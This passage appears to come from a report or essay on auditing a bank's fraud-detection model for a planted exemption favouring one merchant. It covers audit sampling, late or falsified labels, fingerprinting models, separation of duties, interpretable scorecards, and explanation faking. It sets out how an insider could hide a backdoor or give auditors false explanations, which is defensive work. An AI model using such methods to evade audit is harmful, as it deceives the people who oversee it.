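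Many reviews of this kind concentrate on payments just below the threshold, where a detector is most likely to have made a mistake. U.S. Bank's staff used this approach until the bank stopped it. This approach would miss the exemption, because a payment that scores 0.04 is far below a threshold of 0.5. The sample also has to include some of the lowest-scoring payments, even though nearly all of them are genuine.

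### Late, missing and corrupted labels

If cardholders take four weeks to dispute a payment, merchant Z looks normal for the first four weeks. By the end of the fifth, the bank has its first seven or eight disputes, and the gang has taken £45,000. The bank can match payments in the log without labels, which could reveal the exemption after the first order. But this can show only that the detector treats merchant Z differently, not that anyone has exploited it.

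Some frauds never produce a dispute because the cardholder overlooks them. Money laundering is a more serious gap, because the account holder may be taking part and so have no reason to complain. If someone planted an exemption for laundered transfers, the bank might never receive a dispute about them and would have to rely on matched payments, its own investigations or reports from the police and other banks.

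Labels can also be wrong. Some customers dispute purchases they did make, which could cast suspicion on an honest merchant. An employee could also record the gang's orders as customer mistakes. The cluster at merchant Z would then disappear from the fraud figures, and the next version of the detector might learn from the false labels that large orders to merchant Z are safe, in which case nobody would need to maintain the exemption by hand.

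If the bank has refunded 30 cardholders a total of £27,000, its accounts show those payments even if an employee has changed the fraud labels on the transactions. The finance department would expose the discrepancy by comparing refunds with fraud labels each month. To prevent this, the employee would also have to falsify the accounts or persuade the bank to refuse the refunds, and refusing them would give the cardholders good reason to complain again.

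### Controlling changes to the system

The bank can also check whether anyone has changed the detector since approving it. At approval, it can store a copy and calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the detector in use has a different fingerprint, someone has changed it, and the reviewer can score recent payments with both versions. If someone added the exemption after approval, the stored copy would give the fraudulent order 0.90 instead of 0.04, and only the scores for payments to merchant Z would differ between the two versions.

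If the exemption was already in the approved version, the fingerprints match, but the change history may still show who added it and what reason they gave. Legitimate changes also make detection harder, because banks regularly retrain their detectors and each new version scores many payments slightly differently. A bank could keep a fixed set of test payments, including risky orders to each large merchant, and require an explanation whenever a score in the set drops sharply.

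These records are useful only if the person under suspicion can't rewrite them. The developer who trains the detector should therefore not be able to install it, choose the validator's background data, run the official explanation program or edit the outcome labels. With this division, the developer who planted merchant Z's exemption would need help from several colleagues to hide it. A small firm may have too few staff to divide the work this way. A bank that buys the detector, explanations and monitoring reports from one supplier loses much of this separation, even if its own departments are independent.

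### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

Some researchers would avoid the problem by replacing complex detectors with inherently interpretable ones. Baniecki and Biecek describe this as a popular criticism of explanation methods in general. Interpretable detectors include small decision trees and scorecards. A scorecard gives each feature a fixed number of points and adds them up. A reader can follow either model's calculation directly, without LIME, SHAP, synthetic transactions or background data.

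A scorecard would make merchant Z's exemption much harder to hide. The equal-weight fit to the invented detector is a scorecard that starts at −0.10, adds 0.40 for a new device and adds 0.45 for a large amount. The television order gets 0.75 and the other three kinds of payment stay below the 0.5 threshold, so the scorecard makes the same four decisions as the original detector. To get the television order below the threshold, someone would have to deduct more than 0.25 for merchant Z. A scorecard adds the points for each feature separately, so that deduction would apply to every payment to merchant Z, even the most ordinary purchase. With the original detector, SHAP gave the merchant only −0.01 for such a purchase.

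A scorecard might let more frauds through on real data than in this example, because a simple sum cannot represent combinations of features. A scorecard or tree can also be too large to check. If a scorecard contained a separate number for each of 10,000 merchants, a large deduction for one of them could pass as the result of a good payment history. A tree with thousands of branches is readable in principle, but no reviewer would read it all.

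The reader must also see the model that the bank actually uses. Le Merrer and Trédan show that a dishonest provider could answer each query with a different decision tree that reaches the right decision but leaves out the feature the provider wants to hide. Each tree would be easy to understand but would give a false explanation. Someone inside the bank could expose this by comparing the tree in the file with the one in use. This is simpler than checking a set of SHAP values but requires the same access.

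An interpretable detector would still make mistakes. The thief who ordered the television from the cardholder's own computer would score 0.35 on the scorecard and raise no alert. Anyone could see why the score was low, but the bank would learn of the fraud only when the cardholder complained.
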